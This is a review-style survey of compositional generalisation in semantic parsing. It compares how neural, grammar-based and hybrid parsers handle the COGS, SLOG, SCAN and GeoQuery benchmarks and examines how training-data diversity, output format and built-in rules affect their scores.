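| PP in subject | 1 | 29 | 58 | 0 | 93 | 95 |
| Relative clause in indirect object | 37 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 78 | 96 |
| Relative clause in subject | 0 | 30 | 56 | 5 | 62 | 52 |
| Relative clause, indirect-object gap | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Question about subject, active | 98 | 93 | 100 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
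| Question about subject, passive | 100 | 15 | 100 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Question about direct object, verb of giving | 99 | 9 | 29 | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Question about indirect object | 0 | 74 | 41 | 0 | 71 | 100 |
| Question with a modified noun phrase | 37 | 21 | 56 | 41 | 74 | 85 |
| Question reaching into a "that" clause | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 85 |
| All categories | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

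Centre embedding puts one clause in the middle of another, as in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". People can rarely follow more than two or three levels of it, so a model can fail at depth 12 and still do as well as people. The tests at depth 3 are more informative, because the training set includes depths 2 and 4. A small Transformer trained from scratch scored 0% at depth 3, and T5 and LLaMA got only about half to two-thirds right.

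Output length explains part of the networks' trouble with deeper nesting. Li and colleagues found that T5, LLaMA and the small Transformer got none of the deeper sentences right when the formula was longer than any in training. T5 also had trouble with depth itself, scoring 37% on nested PPs, 18% on nested clauses and 0% on centre embedding when the formula was no longer than the longest in training.

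Many of the networks' errors follow a pattern. LLaMA scored 98% on "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", 76% on "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat" and 36% on "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish". Its usual mistake on the second sentence was to interpret the fish as being on the mat. Li and colleagues point out that a rule attaching prepositional phrases to the noun phrase right after the verb would fit the training data. T5 erred even more regularly on questions such as "Who did Noah give the cake to?", treating "who" as the thing given in about 95% of cases. This is the only object role that question words have in the training set. Someone who had seen a few of these answers could have predicted most of the others, although no statement in T5's design implies them.

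The pretrained networks did much better when Li and colleagues repeated the tests with simpler formulas that have no numbered variables, such as sleep(agent = cat). T5's average rose to 72.7% and LLaMA's to 71.3%. On PPs in subjects, T5 rose from 1% to 73% and LLaMA from 29% to 93%. The small Transformer barely improved, at 28.7%. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two formats directly, because the simpler one is ambiguous. It gives "A cat wanted to sleep" the same formula as a sentence in which one cat wants another to sleep. Even so, numbering the variables correctly must have been a large part of the difficulty for T5 and LLaMA. *ReCOGS* reaches a similar conclusion about COGS.

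Accuracy on deep centre embedding stayed below 10% in the simpler format. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) first trained T5 to transform sentence structures, which raised its accuracy on deep centre embedding by 8 or 14 points, depending on the method. T5 dates from 2020 and this LLaMA from 2023, so neither is a good guide to how current models would do.

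### Why the AM parser scores zero on two categories

The AM parser got every question of the form "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong. The correct tree links "what" to "saw", and that link has to cross over the main verb "say". Li and colleagues used a version of the parser that searches only for trees without crossing links, so it could not find the correct one. Another version, whose search method allows crossing links, scored 36% on these questions but did worse on most other categories.

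The parser's other score of 0% is on relative clauses such as the one in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to". Li and colleagues attribute this to the supertagger, which can only use fragments from the training set and is biased towards common ones. The correct fragment for "gave" is rare in the training set, and the parser chose a more frequent one that assigned the wrong role to the cat. The same bias explains why its accuracy on questions about objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed. In one typical error, it analysed "What did Emma sell to Liam?" as if "what" were the seller and Emma the goods.

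Neither zero shows a gap in the rules for combining fragments. Wei suggests that the parser scored zero because Apply and Modify cannot express either construction. The 36% score shows that this is wrong for the questions, and for the relative clauses it conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that the right fragment was available but rare. Someone who knew the search method could have predicted the zero on the questions without running the parser, but predicting the zero on the relative clauses would have required knowing how the supertagger responds to rare fragments.

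### What word-order direction adds

*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* keeps the AM parser's general design, a neural supertagger followed by fixed rules, but replaces the fragments with CCG types, which specify which side of a word its arguments are on. A PP that modifies a noun then has the type NP\NP in every position, so the supertagger doesn't need a new label when the noun is in the subject. Direction also determines who did what. The rule that joins a transitive verb to a following noun phrase makes the noun phrase the theme, while the rule that joins a noun phrase to a following verb phrase usually makes the noun phrase the agent.

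According to Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, the AM parser typically misread "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". It took "the house" as the subject of "screamed", because that is the nearest noun phrase, and then attached "the baby on a tray" somewhere else. Directed types rule out this error. The preposition "in" needs a noun phrase on its right, and if "the house" combines with "screamed" first, "in" is left without one and the sentence has no complete parse. Every complete parse therefore has the baby as the one who screamed. With BERT in both systems, accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects was 93% for the CCG parser and 58% for the AM parser.

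The evidence beyond this category is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the CCG parser beat the AM parser in all five categories that involve a change of position and lost in all six depth categories, with average margins of 29.9 and 31.9 points. But relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, where the AM parser scored zero, account for almost two-thirds of the CCG parser's lead. Without them, its average lead is 13 points. Except on PPs in subjects, its remaining leads are between 4 and 7 points, less than the variation between seeds. The depth categories can't show whether direction helps, because the AM parser scored 99.5% or more on all of them. The paper acknowledges that the two parsers also differ in their training and in how they produce formulas, and that direction cannot be removed from CCG to test its effect separately.

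The designer also chose the types with the benchmark in mind. The parser's 26 types and 37 rules for combining them cover every structure in COGS and SLOG. It replaces CCG's general rules of type-raising and composition with special-purpose types, including one for relative clauses in which the missing phrase is the recipient. High scores therefore show that a supertagger can learn to use a suitable set of types, but not that the same rules would cover sentences the designer had not considered.

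The overall ranking is also uncertain. With BERT, the CCG parser scored 75.9% and the AM parser 70.8%, a gap smaller than the CCG parser's standard deviation between seeds (6.4 points). The CCG parser's 90.7%, with DeBERTa, is the best of its nine results with different pretrained networks. The other eight ranged from 69.8% to 79.9%, and two of the larger networks did worse than their smaller versions. Nobody has tested the AM parser with DeBERTa, so the 20-point gap between 90.7% and 70.8% combines the effects of a better network and different rules.

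Explicit rules guarantee little about how well a parser handles nested "that" clauses. With BERT, the CCG parser averaged 18.8% accuracy at depth 3, with a standard deviation of 34.4 points over ten seeds, so a few runs must have done well while most failed almost completely. With DeBERTa, the mean rose to 81.9%, but one of the ten runs scored 2.7%. The rules were the same in every run, so the variation came from the supertagger.

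### An automaton that learns to combine types

Wei's cellular automaton, the network described earlier, repeatedly updates each word's state instead of using fixed rules to combine types. It averaged 67.3%, close to the AM parser's average, and scored 100% in nine of the 17 categories and above 99% in two more.

The phrase "without hand-written rules" in the title of Wei's paper needs some qualification. Wei designed 24 types and a set of merging rules, used the rules to parse the training sentences, and trained the automaton to reproduce those parses. Fixed code then converts the automaton's output into formulas. The automaton did learn to combine types by itself, but it learned from examples that the written rules had produced, whereas T5 had only the sentences and formulas to learn from.

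The automaton's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over ten seeds, and its scores in 15 categories were identical every time. Its intermediate scores came from getting some kinds of sentence entirely right and others entirely wrong. For example, it scored 41.4% on questions with modified noun phrases. Wei divided these questions into ten patterns according to the role of the question word, whether the verb was active or passive, and whether there was a relative clause. The automaton got every sentence right in six patterns and every sentence wrong in the other four. It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?".

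The SLOG training set contains questions about objects, such as "What did Emma see?". This contradicts Wei's explanation that the automaton fails on such questions because the training set has no questions and so never showed it a verb whose object had moved to the front. A narrower version of the explanation may still hold for verbs like "award", which never occur in training questions and which keep one of their two objects when the other moves to the front, but it cannot account for the failures on simple transitive verbs.

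Whatever the cause, the automaton shows that learned rules are not always less predictable than written ones. After testing one run, a researcher could have predicted almost exactly which kinds of sentence the next run would get wrong, but could not have done the same for the CCG parser's nested clauses, even with all 37 rules available.

### Are the structural tests fair?

If the training data don't determine the right answer, a wrong answer may not reflect a flaw in the model. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a learner that computes each answer by working up a tree, applying a function at each step. During training it is given the correct value at every step and stores each combination of inputs, with its result, in a lookup table. A training set is fair if this learner then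 gets every possible case right, which it does if the set includes every combination of inputs that each function in the tree can receive.

Their worked example uses eight logical sentences, such as T ⇒ ¬F ("true implies not false"). The second half of each sentence has either ¬, which reverses a truth value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. The training set contains four sentences:

T ⇒ εF, T ⇒ ¬F, F ⇒ ¬T, F ⇒ εT

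The training sentences show what ¬ and ε each do to T and to F, and what ⇒ does with all four pairs of truth values. For the new sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F and gets "false". If ¬T had never occurred in training, the learner's table would have no entry for it, and the data would not determine the answer.

Moisio and colleagues apply this definition to COGS. One function combines a subject with a verb phrase to form a sentence. Simple noun phrases all have formulas of the same shape, so testing a familiar noun in a new role is fair. A noun phrase containing a prepositional phrase has a formula of a different shape, and testing it as a subject is unfair because the function never receives a subject of that shape in training. By this reading, all three structural types in COGS are unfair.

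According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test with prepositional phrases in subjects is not well-posed. They found that lexical tests become harder if the new word is used less like other words of its class, that the structural test becomes easier if some test sentences are added to the training set, and that pretrained language models handle the structure without difficulty if it appeared elsewhere in their training data. Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that this structural test is harder than the lexical ones. The third finding also has to be reconciled with the 0% that T5 and BART scored on the original COGS formulas, since the pretraining data of both surely included many sentences with prepositional phrases in the subject.

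Moisio and colleagues also object to the definition itself. Geiger and colleagues present the lookup-table condition as sufficient for fairness, but elsewhere call it a minimal requirement. If it were necessary, it would be unfair to expect a model to handle a new structure. But people easily understand sentences with more complicated subjects than any they have met before, and Moisio and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do.

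Much of this dispute depends on what the lookup table records. Four sentences are enough in the logical example because ⇒ receives only a truth value, not the expression that produced it. If the function for sentences likewise received only the entity that the subject refers to, and copied the rest of the subject's formula unchanged, testing PPs in subjects would be fair, because "the cake" and "the cake on the table" would both supply an entity. The training sentences allow this assumption but do not require it, and the same is true of using a single category, NP, for subjects and objects.

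In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) work out, without training a model, which words or structures one would have to treat as equivalent for the COGS test sentences to follow from the training sentences. The required equivalences differ among the 21 types of test. Their analysis identifies the assumptions each test requires, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is fair.

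SLOG's training set includes 100 standalone noun phrases with PPs and 100 with relative clauses, to help models learn that such phrases are not confined to objects. T5 still scored below 1% on subjects with either modifier in the standard format.

The depth tests in COGS have a more practical flaw. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so the correct outputs for long test sentences contain numbers that never occur in training. Moisio and colleagues consider these tests practically impossible for sequence-to-sequence models, so the scores of zero for nested clauses on COGS are poor evidence about nesting. SLOG's tests at depth 3 are better evidence because its training set contains deeper sentences.

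Comparing scores across different kinds of system may also be unfair. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that a training set would be pointless if designers could write the rules into the system, and that a compiler, a hybrid of rules and networks, and a pure Transformer therefore face different problems. On this view, the CCG parser's 75.9% and T5's 40.6% measure different things. The CCG parser starts with rules that already cover the test structures and has to learn when to use them, whereas T5 has to find a rule of the right scope among the many that fit its training data. The comparison is still reasonable for an engineer who needs a working parser, as long as the parser's input will resemble the sentences its rules were designed for.

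## Experiments that change the training data

T5 and BART scored 0% on COGS sentences with a prepositional phrase (PP) in the subject. The cause could be a limitation of sequence-to-sequence networks or the contents of the training set. Researchers can test this by changing the training sentences and retraining, while keeping the network and the test the same. Several groups have done this and found that the data accounts for much of the failure, though they disagree about which property of the data matters.

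### Accidents of the COGS output format

A COGS score measures whether a network reproduces one particular notation for a meaning, symbol by symbol. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) rewrote the data in several ways meant to preserve the meanings, and trained small Transformers and LSTMs on each version.

Their smallest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore from variable names, so that x_3 became 3. This raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object is a name, such as "Paula", that occurs in training only as a one-word example. In the original formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times and "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. A network that has just produced a comma is therefore strongly biased towards producing "x" next, even where a name belongs.

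The nesting tests have a different problem. Their long formulas need variable numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables. This exposed the networks to high numbers without adding deeper nesting, and both kinds of network then did far better than the best published results on nested PPs and nested clauses.

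For PPs in subjects, the obstacle is more subtle. Subjects in the training set never contain a PP, so the term for a PP never involves a low variable number such as 1, and it never comes first among the relations in a formula. The correct formulas for the test sentences need both. Not one of the networks' outputs put the PP term first. Wu and colleagues tried to loosen these associations with three kinds of added material:

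- In 5% of the training examples with a PP, they moved the object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended".
- They inserted the filler word "um" one to three times in 5% of the training examples with a PP, which shifts the numbers of the words after it.
- They added participial phrases to 15% of the examples, in both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". In one version these phrases had their own label in the formulas, and in an easier version they had the same label as PPs.

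The table gives the average accuracy on PPs in subjects over 20 runs.

| Added to the training set | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects moved to the front, and "um" | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases, own label | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases, same label as PPs | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures were mostly due to how variables were named. Their revised benchmark, which gives variables random numbers, was also hard. On prepositional phrases in subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both did better when the numbers followed word position again, so the original numbering had helped the networks in some ways and hurt them in others.

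Moisio and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. If participial phrases help by linking modifiers to low numbers and early positions, having them in subjects should be enough, because objects come late in the sentence. But when Moisio and colleagues removed the phrases from objects, accuracy fell from 32.0% in their replication to 0.2%. When participial phrases shared the label of PPs, removing them from objects made little difference (83.8% before, 81.8% after). In that version, however, "painting" behaves exactly like a new preposition and appears in subjects in the training data, so the test has become a lexical one.

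This is a good argument against one row of the table, but it doesn't challenge the gain from "um" and from moving the objects. Moisio and colleagues accept that gain as evidence that format matters, but point out that 20.5% is far below the scores near 100% that Transformers reach on many lexical tests.

### More ways to build a noun phrase

Participial phrases in objects help a network handle PPs in subjects, an effect that Moisio and colleagues attribute to type diversity. They define type diversity as the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, since both combine a determiner with a noun. "A cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" count as another. COGS has about 400 nouns, but it builds noun phrases in only three ways: from a determiner and a noun, from a name, and with a PP.

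To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues rewrote COGS in Grammatical Framework, a programming language for grammars, and added constructions one after another, always keeping PPs out of subjects. They trained 12 Transformers on each version. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Training set | Example | Accuracy on PPs in subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original constructions | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7 ± 1.7% |
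| + participial phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone … | 6.2 ± 4.3% |
| + participial phrases in objects | … a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8 ± 8.5% |
| + adjectives | A big dog … a small mouse. | 26.0 ± 13.7% |
| + relative clauses | … a small mouse that walked. | 55.4 ± 18.2% |
| + plurals | Big dogs eating a bone saw cats … | 69.3 ± 12.7% |
| + tenses | Big dogs eating a bone see cats … | 73.3 ± 10.2% |
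| + two artificial constructions | Big dogs a1 a bone see cats … | 92.4 ± 1.9% |

The richest training set has 60% more words and symbols than the original, which could have explained the improvement. Moisio and colleagues checked this by enlarging the original set by 60% with sentences of the old kinds, for example by turning "Mary saw a cat on a mat" into "Emma painted a cup on a table". Accuracy was 2.1% before and 1.7% after. The tenses are another check, since they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. They raised average accuracy by four points, less than half the standard deviation between seeds.

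An explicit grammar has a single category NP because a designer or the annotators of a treebank put it there. In these experiments the network has to learn from examples that subjects and objects accept the same phrases. If only names and simple noun phrases occur in both positions, there is little reason to expect that PPs can too. If adjectives, relative clauses and participial phrases also occur in both, the absence of PPs from subjects looks more like an accident of the training data.

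Moisio and colleagues added the constructions in a single order, so the table does not show how much each would contribute alone. The last additions also closely resemble PPs. "The dog a2 a deck" has a noun, a linking word and another noun phrase, as "the dog on a deck" does, and its formula has the same shape with a different label. Some of the rise from 73% to 92% may therefore come from similarity instead of variety. Moisio and colleagues make a similar point about a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald, which found that language models can learn the pattern of "a beautiful five days" without having seen it if the training data contain related phrases. They suspect that the close resemblance between the phrases matters more there than diversity does.

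These scores can't show whether the networks learned too broad a rule, because COGS tests only the meanings of grammatical sentences. A network that treats every object phrase as a possible subject would pass the PP test, but it would also accept "Him slept", as the toy grammar with a single NP category does.

### 120 versions of SCAN

The artificial commands of SCAN allowed Moisio and colleagues to vary type diversity on three levels at once. For each level, they held one item out of longer commands, leaving only a very simple example of it in training:

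- Among verbs, the held-out item was "jump". They added up to 90 invented verbs to the training set.
- Among verb phrases, it was the pattern with "opposite", in which "walk opposite right" means turn right twice and then walk. They added up to 90 invented patterns. With "avaa", for example, "walk avaa left" means turn left, walk, turn left twice.
- At the top level, it was a word that puts three verb phrases into a particular order. They added up to 16 other words of this sort.

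Combining five amounts of verb diversity, six of verb-phrase diversity and four at the top level gave 120 training sets of roughly equal size. Training on each set with 14 different seeds produced 1,680 networks, each with about a million weights.

On all three levels, accuracy was about 0–3% when the held-out item had few others of its type, and rose to 60–90% when it had many. Moisio and colleagues found no significant difference between the lexical level and the two structural ones. They conclude that structural generalisation is not inherently harder for Transformers, and that it looked harder in COGS because the dataset has hundreds of nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase.

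SCAN alone would be weak evidence for this conclusion, because a single word marks each structure there. A network can learn what "opposite" does much as it learns what "jump" does. In COGS, a prepositional phrase can begin with "in", "on" or "beside", and only its position shows which noun it modifies. The COGS results are therefore better evidence, although accuracy on the natural constructions reached only 73%.

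Adding more verb-phrase patterns to the training data had mixed effects on accuracy on "jump". As the number of added patterns went from 0 to 90, accuracy rose from 3% to 14% with ten added verbs, but fell from 93% to 76% with 90 added verbs. The training sets were all about the same size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each.

These results also conflict with a popular way of measuring how hard a test is. In 2020 Keysers and colleagues proposed compound divergence, which compares how often combinations of elements occur in the training and test sets. Networks did worse as the divergence grew in their data, but better in the SCAN experiments, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 on the three levels. The SCAN test set stayed the same, and the divergence grew because the training set contained more constructions that the test did not use. A single number for the difference between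 two data sets doesn't show whether the test is unfamiliar or the training set is varied.

### What variety did not fix on SLOG

Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13 of the 17 categories in SLOG. They left out the three categories with deeper nesting, because these use variable numbers not seen in training, and one kind of question that Transformers already answered almost perfectly. With a simpler format and more varied sentences, average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%.

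Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% on centre embedding at depth 3 and from near zero to about 35% on prepositional phrases in subjects, but only from 0.0% to 1.8% on relative clauses in subjects. Adding more verb tenses to the training data helped with questions about something inside a "that" clause, but not with nested "that" clauses.

The order of terms in the output also affected how often the networks made errors. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the original order requires the network to output who received something and what was returned before it outputs the term for the jacket. Networks trained with that order put the question mark into more than one role in 63.2% of their answers to such questions, compared with 18.1% when the term for the jacket came first. The two orders are logically equivalent, so this result supports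 Wu and colleagues' view that a benchmark can penalise a network for reasons unrelated to meaning.

In Moisio and colleagues' experiments, accuracy usually levelled off before 100% and varied widely between seeds. They used only one set of training settings per experiment, and they do not claim that enough variety would make a Transformer perfect.

### Quantity and coverage

If variety matters so much, it is less clear what to expect from simply training larger networks on more data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this with tasks built from interchangeable modules. Each task is a function of the form

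f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here x is a list of input numbers, each module is a matrix Θₖ, and zₖ is how strongly the task uses module k. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. With 16 modules and three per task, there are 560 possible combinations, not counting differences in strength. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain networks, without attention, on some combinations and tested them on others.

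The networks improved on unseen combinations as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough tasks, as the networks themselves grew. Larger networks could have done worse, since they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues offer a reason why they did not. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, so memorising them all soon requires a very large network. They prove that a network can combine the modules correctly with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

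The result also depended on which combinations the training set covered. A network can't use a module it has never seen. It also does badly if the modules fall into separate groups and modules from different groups never occur together, because several different sets of modules would then produce the same training data. Performance suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

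In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of which combinations it includes. They trained an image network to name two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape, and withheld some pairings from training. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one pairing during training, accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on unseen pairings than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images.

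That setting is extreme. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can tell the network whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. The more informative experiments increased the number of pairings. Once training covered more than 75% of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most data sets. The network's internal representations had also changed, so that the one for a red square was close to the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "square". When that holds exactly, the representation of an unseen pairing follows from three others:

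blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that once a network has this additive structure, two pairings per value are enough for perfect generalisation, under some further conditions. In practice, their networks needed far more pairings to develop the structure.

These studies concern artificial functions and pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about language. Their results agree with those from the enlarged COGS set, where adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds made no difference. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also reports that compositional reasoning improved consistently with model size, while reasoning by analogy sometimes got worse. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) found that the number of examples needed to generalise on a two-step task grew as a power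 of the number of symbols, so a larger vocabulary can offset much of the benefit of a larger data set.

### Large language models and what they have already seen

Large language models train on far more varied sentences than any version of COGS contains. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reached 99.2% on the COGS generalisation set without adjusting any weights. They prompted the model with instructions and examples, using 28 fixed examples and others chosen from a pool of 89 training examples. The smaller networks in earlier studies had trained on about 24,000 examples.

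The designers specified much of the procedure. A series of prompts makes the model find the sentence's clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. A program then selects one to three similar examples from the pool, and the model translates a series of simpler sentences before the full one. Some COGS sentences have 12 nested "that" clauses. For those, Drozdov and colleagues repeated the prompt that extracts the outermost clause until none remained. The recursion therefore came from the designers, much as it does in a parser with a neural supertagger and fixed rules.

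They also used formulas without variables, the ambiguous notation that greatly helped T5 on SLOG. Because the 99.2% came from a large model, a hand-designed procedure and an easier notation together, we can't tell from it how the model would do without the other two.

According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that larger fine-tuned models did no better than smaller ones on out-of-distribution (OOD) semantic parsing, and sometimes did worse. When the examples were in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

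Comparisons on these benchmarks still rely on outdated models. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, from July 2026, uses the 2023 scores of T5 and LLaMA, about 40% each, to represent networks without explicit rules. A model from 2022 could nearly solve COGS with help, so current models would probably score well on it. But a high score from a current model would not mean the same thing as one in Moisio and colleagues' experiments.

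PPs in subjects are not new to a pretrained model, because any large collection of text contains a huge number of sentences like "The cake on the table burned". But the model may not have seen the matching formulas, which were a large part of the difficulty for T5 and LLaMA on SLOG. COGS has also been public since 2020, so a recent model may have trained on its test sentences and their answers.

*COGITAO* (2025) is a benchmark of visual puzzles that measures how a model generalises from a known set of training examples. It too cannot measure this for commercial models whose training data are secret. The paper still reports results for some of those models, given five examples in the prompt, but only as a point of reference.

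One way to test how a pretrained model generalises is to teach it something it is unlikely to know. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on unseen two-step programs. It counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. After training on single steps, or on random two-step programs, the models solved between 0% and 2.2% of the problems. Many two-step programs have a shortcut, meaning a simpler program that gives the same results. After training on just 100 two-step examples chosen to have no shortcut, the models solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4%, in order of size. Scores fell steadily as more of the 100 were replaced with examples that had a shortcut. Even for these recent models, a small number of examples without shortcuts made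 more difference than pretraining or an eightfold increase in size.

### Training a network to prefer grammar-like rules

All these experiments improve the evidence in the training set. Researchers can also change the network's inductive bias so that it generalises as intended from weaker evidence. In a Bayesian model such as Teh's, the designer specifies this bias as a prior. Designers can't write a prior directly into a neural network, but they can give it a similar bias through meta-learning, which means training it on many small tasks that have the desired structure.

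In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a Transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own made-up words and rules. In every round the network saw a few worked examples from a new language and had to interpret further phrases in it. Because word meanings changed between rounds, the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to infer rules from examples and combine them. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained in this way infer and combine rules much more as people do. These networks also reproduce human departures from strict rules, which a purely symbolic model would not. On COGS, the same method gave the network practice with new words in familiar roles. This brought its error rate on lexical tests below 1%, but it still failed all three types of structural test, which required it to put familiar structures in new places.

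McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started from an explicit prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They drew many languages from the prior and searched for initial weights θ from which a network would learn any of them quickly. In outline, the search minimises

Σ p(g) · error(new strings of g, after brief training on g from θ)

where the sum runs over languages g, and p(g) is the prior probability of each. The resulting weights contain no rules that anyone can read, but a network that starts from them behaves roughly as if it had the prior. According to Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake and McCoy, it can learn formal languages from small numbers of examples, and this kind of training also substantially improves how networks handle strings longer than those in training.

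Both methods transfer a preference from a symbolic system to a network. This makes the network's behaviour easier to predict, at least on tasks like those it was trained on, but does not guarantee it. Teh's prior determines what the model predicts after any unseen history, whereas a network trained to imitate a prior must be tested to find out how closely it matches that prior.

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) applied a similar idea to T5, which had already trained on ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, T5 trained on rearranging sentences according to descriptions of changes to their syntactic trees. A program generated the descriptions at random, so this extra training did not target any one later task. It produced the gains of 8 or 14 points on SLOG's deep centre embedding, but T5 still got more than three-quarters of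 those sentences wrong.

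## Tests on text written by people

COGS sentences draw on about 400 nouns and three ways of building a noun phrase. People who write their own sentences use many more words and constructions, and often phrase the same request in different ways. A grammar that generalises perfectly from its rules may therefore have no rule for some of the sentences people write.

### Learning a grammar from questions

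Shaw and colleagues tested a grammar-based parser, NQG, and the pretrained sequence-to-sequence model T5 on both kinds of text. NQG learns its grammar from pairs of strings, such as a question and the matching database query. Each rule rewrites the symbol NT as two strings at once:

NT → ⟨largest NT₁, largest(NT₁)⟩

The first string is part of a question and the second is the corresponding part of the query. Whatever replaces NT₁ in the question determines what replaces it in the query.

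The learning program starts with one rule for each training example. This grammar reproduces the training data but can interpret almost nothing else. The program then searches for more general rules, guided by the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the grammar that gives the shortest combined description of the grammar and the data. The length in bits is

L = l_N · C_N + l_T · C_T − Σ log₂(correct derivations / all derivations)

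C_N is the number of NT symbols in the rules, and C_T is the number of words and query symbols. l_N and l_T are the numbers of bits needed to encode one symbol of each kind. The sum over the training examples penalises ambiguity. For instance, if half of the grammar's derivations for a question lead to a wrong query, that question adds one bit.

For geography questions, Shaw and colleagues set l_N to 1 and l_T to 8. Suppose the grammar has rules for "state" and "river", plus two memorised rules that translate "largest state" as largest(state) and "largest river" as largest(river). Each memorised rule contains six words and query symbols in total, counting the parentheses, so it takes up 48 bits. The general rule above has four such symbols and two NTs to the right of its arrow, which take up 34 bits. Replacing both memorised rules with the general rule shortens the grammar by 62 bits. The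 new grammar can also translate "largest city" if it has a rule for "city". At each step, the program adds the rule that shortens the grammar most, provided that the grammar can still derive every training example. It stops when no rule would make the grammar shorter.

The grammar has only one symbol for all phrases, so it allows many wrong derivations. A network built on BERT scores the use of each rule in the context of the whole question, and the parser returns the query from the highest-scoring derivation. If the grammar has no derivation for a question, the parser gives no answer.

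### Coverage and precision

NQG scored 100% on four tests from SCAN, the data set of artificial commands. T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million weights, scored 99.5% on one of them and between 14% and 62% on the other three. A small grammar generated the SCAN commands, so NQG had a short grammar to find.

GeoQuery contains questions that people wrote about the geography of the United States. On its ordinary test set, NQG scored 76.8% and T5-Base scored 92.9%. NQG's accuracy is the product of its coverage (how many questions it answered) and its precision (how many of those answers were right):

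0.802 × 0.957 = 0.768

NQG lost about 20 points by giving no answer and only about three by giving a wrong one.

Shaw and colleagues also divided GeoQuery in three harder ways. In the template split, the test queries have forms that do not occur in training. In the length split, the test queries are longer than the training queries. The TMCD split makes the combinations of query symbols in the training and test sets as different as possible, while ensuring that every individual symbol occurs in training. The hybrid in the table uses NQG's answer if there is one and T5's otherwise. The last two rows are approximate values derived from the other figures.

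| | Ordinary | Template | Length | TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQG coverage | 80.2% | 64.5% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| NQG precision | 95.7% | 95.8% | 86.4% | 94.1% |
| NQG accuracy | 76.8% | 61.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| T5-Base accuracy | 92.9% | 87.0% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| Hybrid accuracy | 92.9% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| T5 on questions NQG answers | 96% | 93% | 56% | 89% |
| T5 on the other questions | 81% | 76% | 26% | 28% |

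Even on the TMCD split, NQG was right 94.1% of the time when it answered, but it answered fewer than half of the questions. T5 also did well on the questions that NQG answered, so part of NQG's high precision comes from answering easier ones. T5 got only about 28% of the questions that NQG did not answer right, so both systems failed on most of the hard questions. The grammar had a large advantage only on longer queries, where T5 systematically failed to produce outputs much longer than the longest in training.

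Some of T5's errors on the TMCD split resemble those of an n-gram model. In 52 of its 201 wrong answers, the first mistake came where the correct symbol had never followed the previous two symbols in the training queries. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the query should combine "major" directly with "river", a sequence that never occurs in training. T5 instead produced "major" followed by "intersection", which occurs 28 times in training. It also added a placeholder for a place name that was not in the question. A T5 model with 3 billion weights did slightly worse than the smaller T5-Base on all three of the harder splits.

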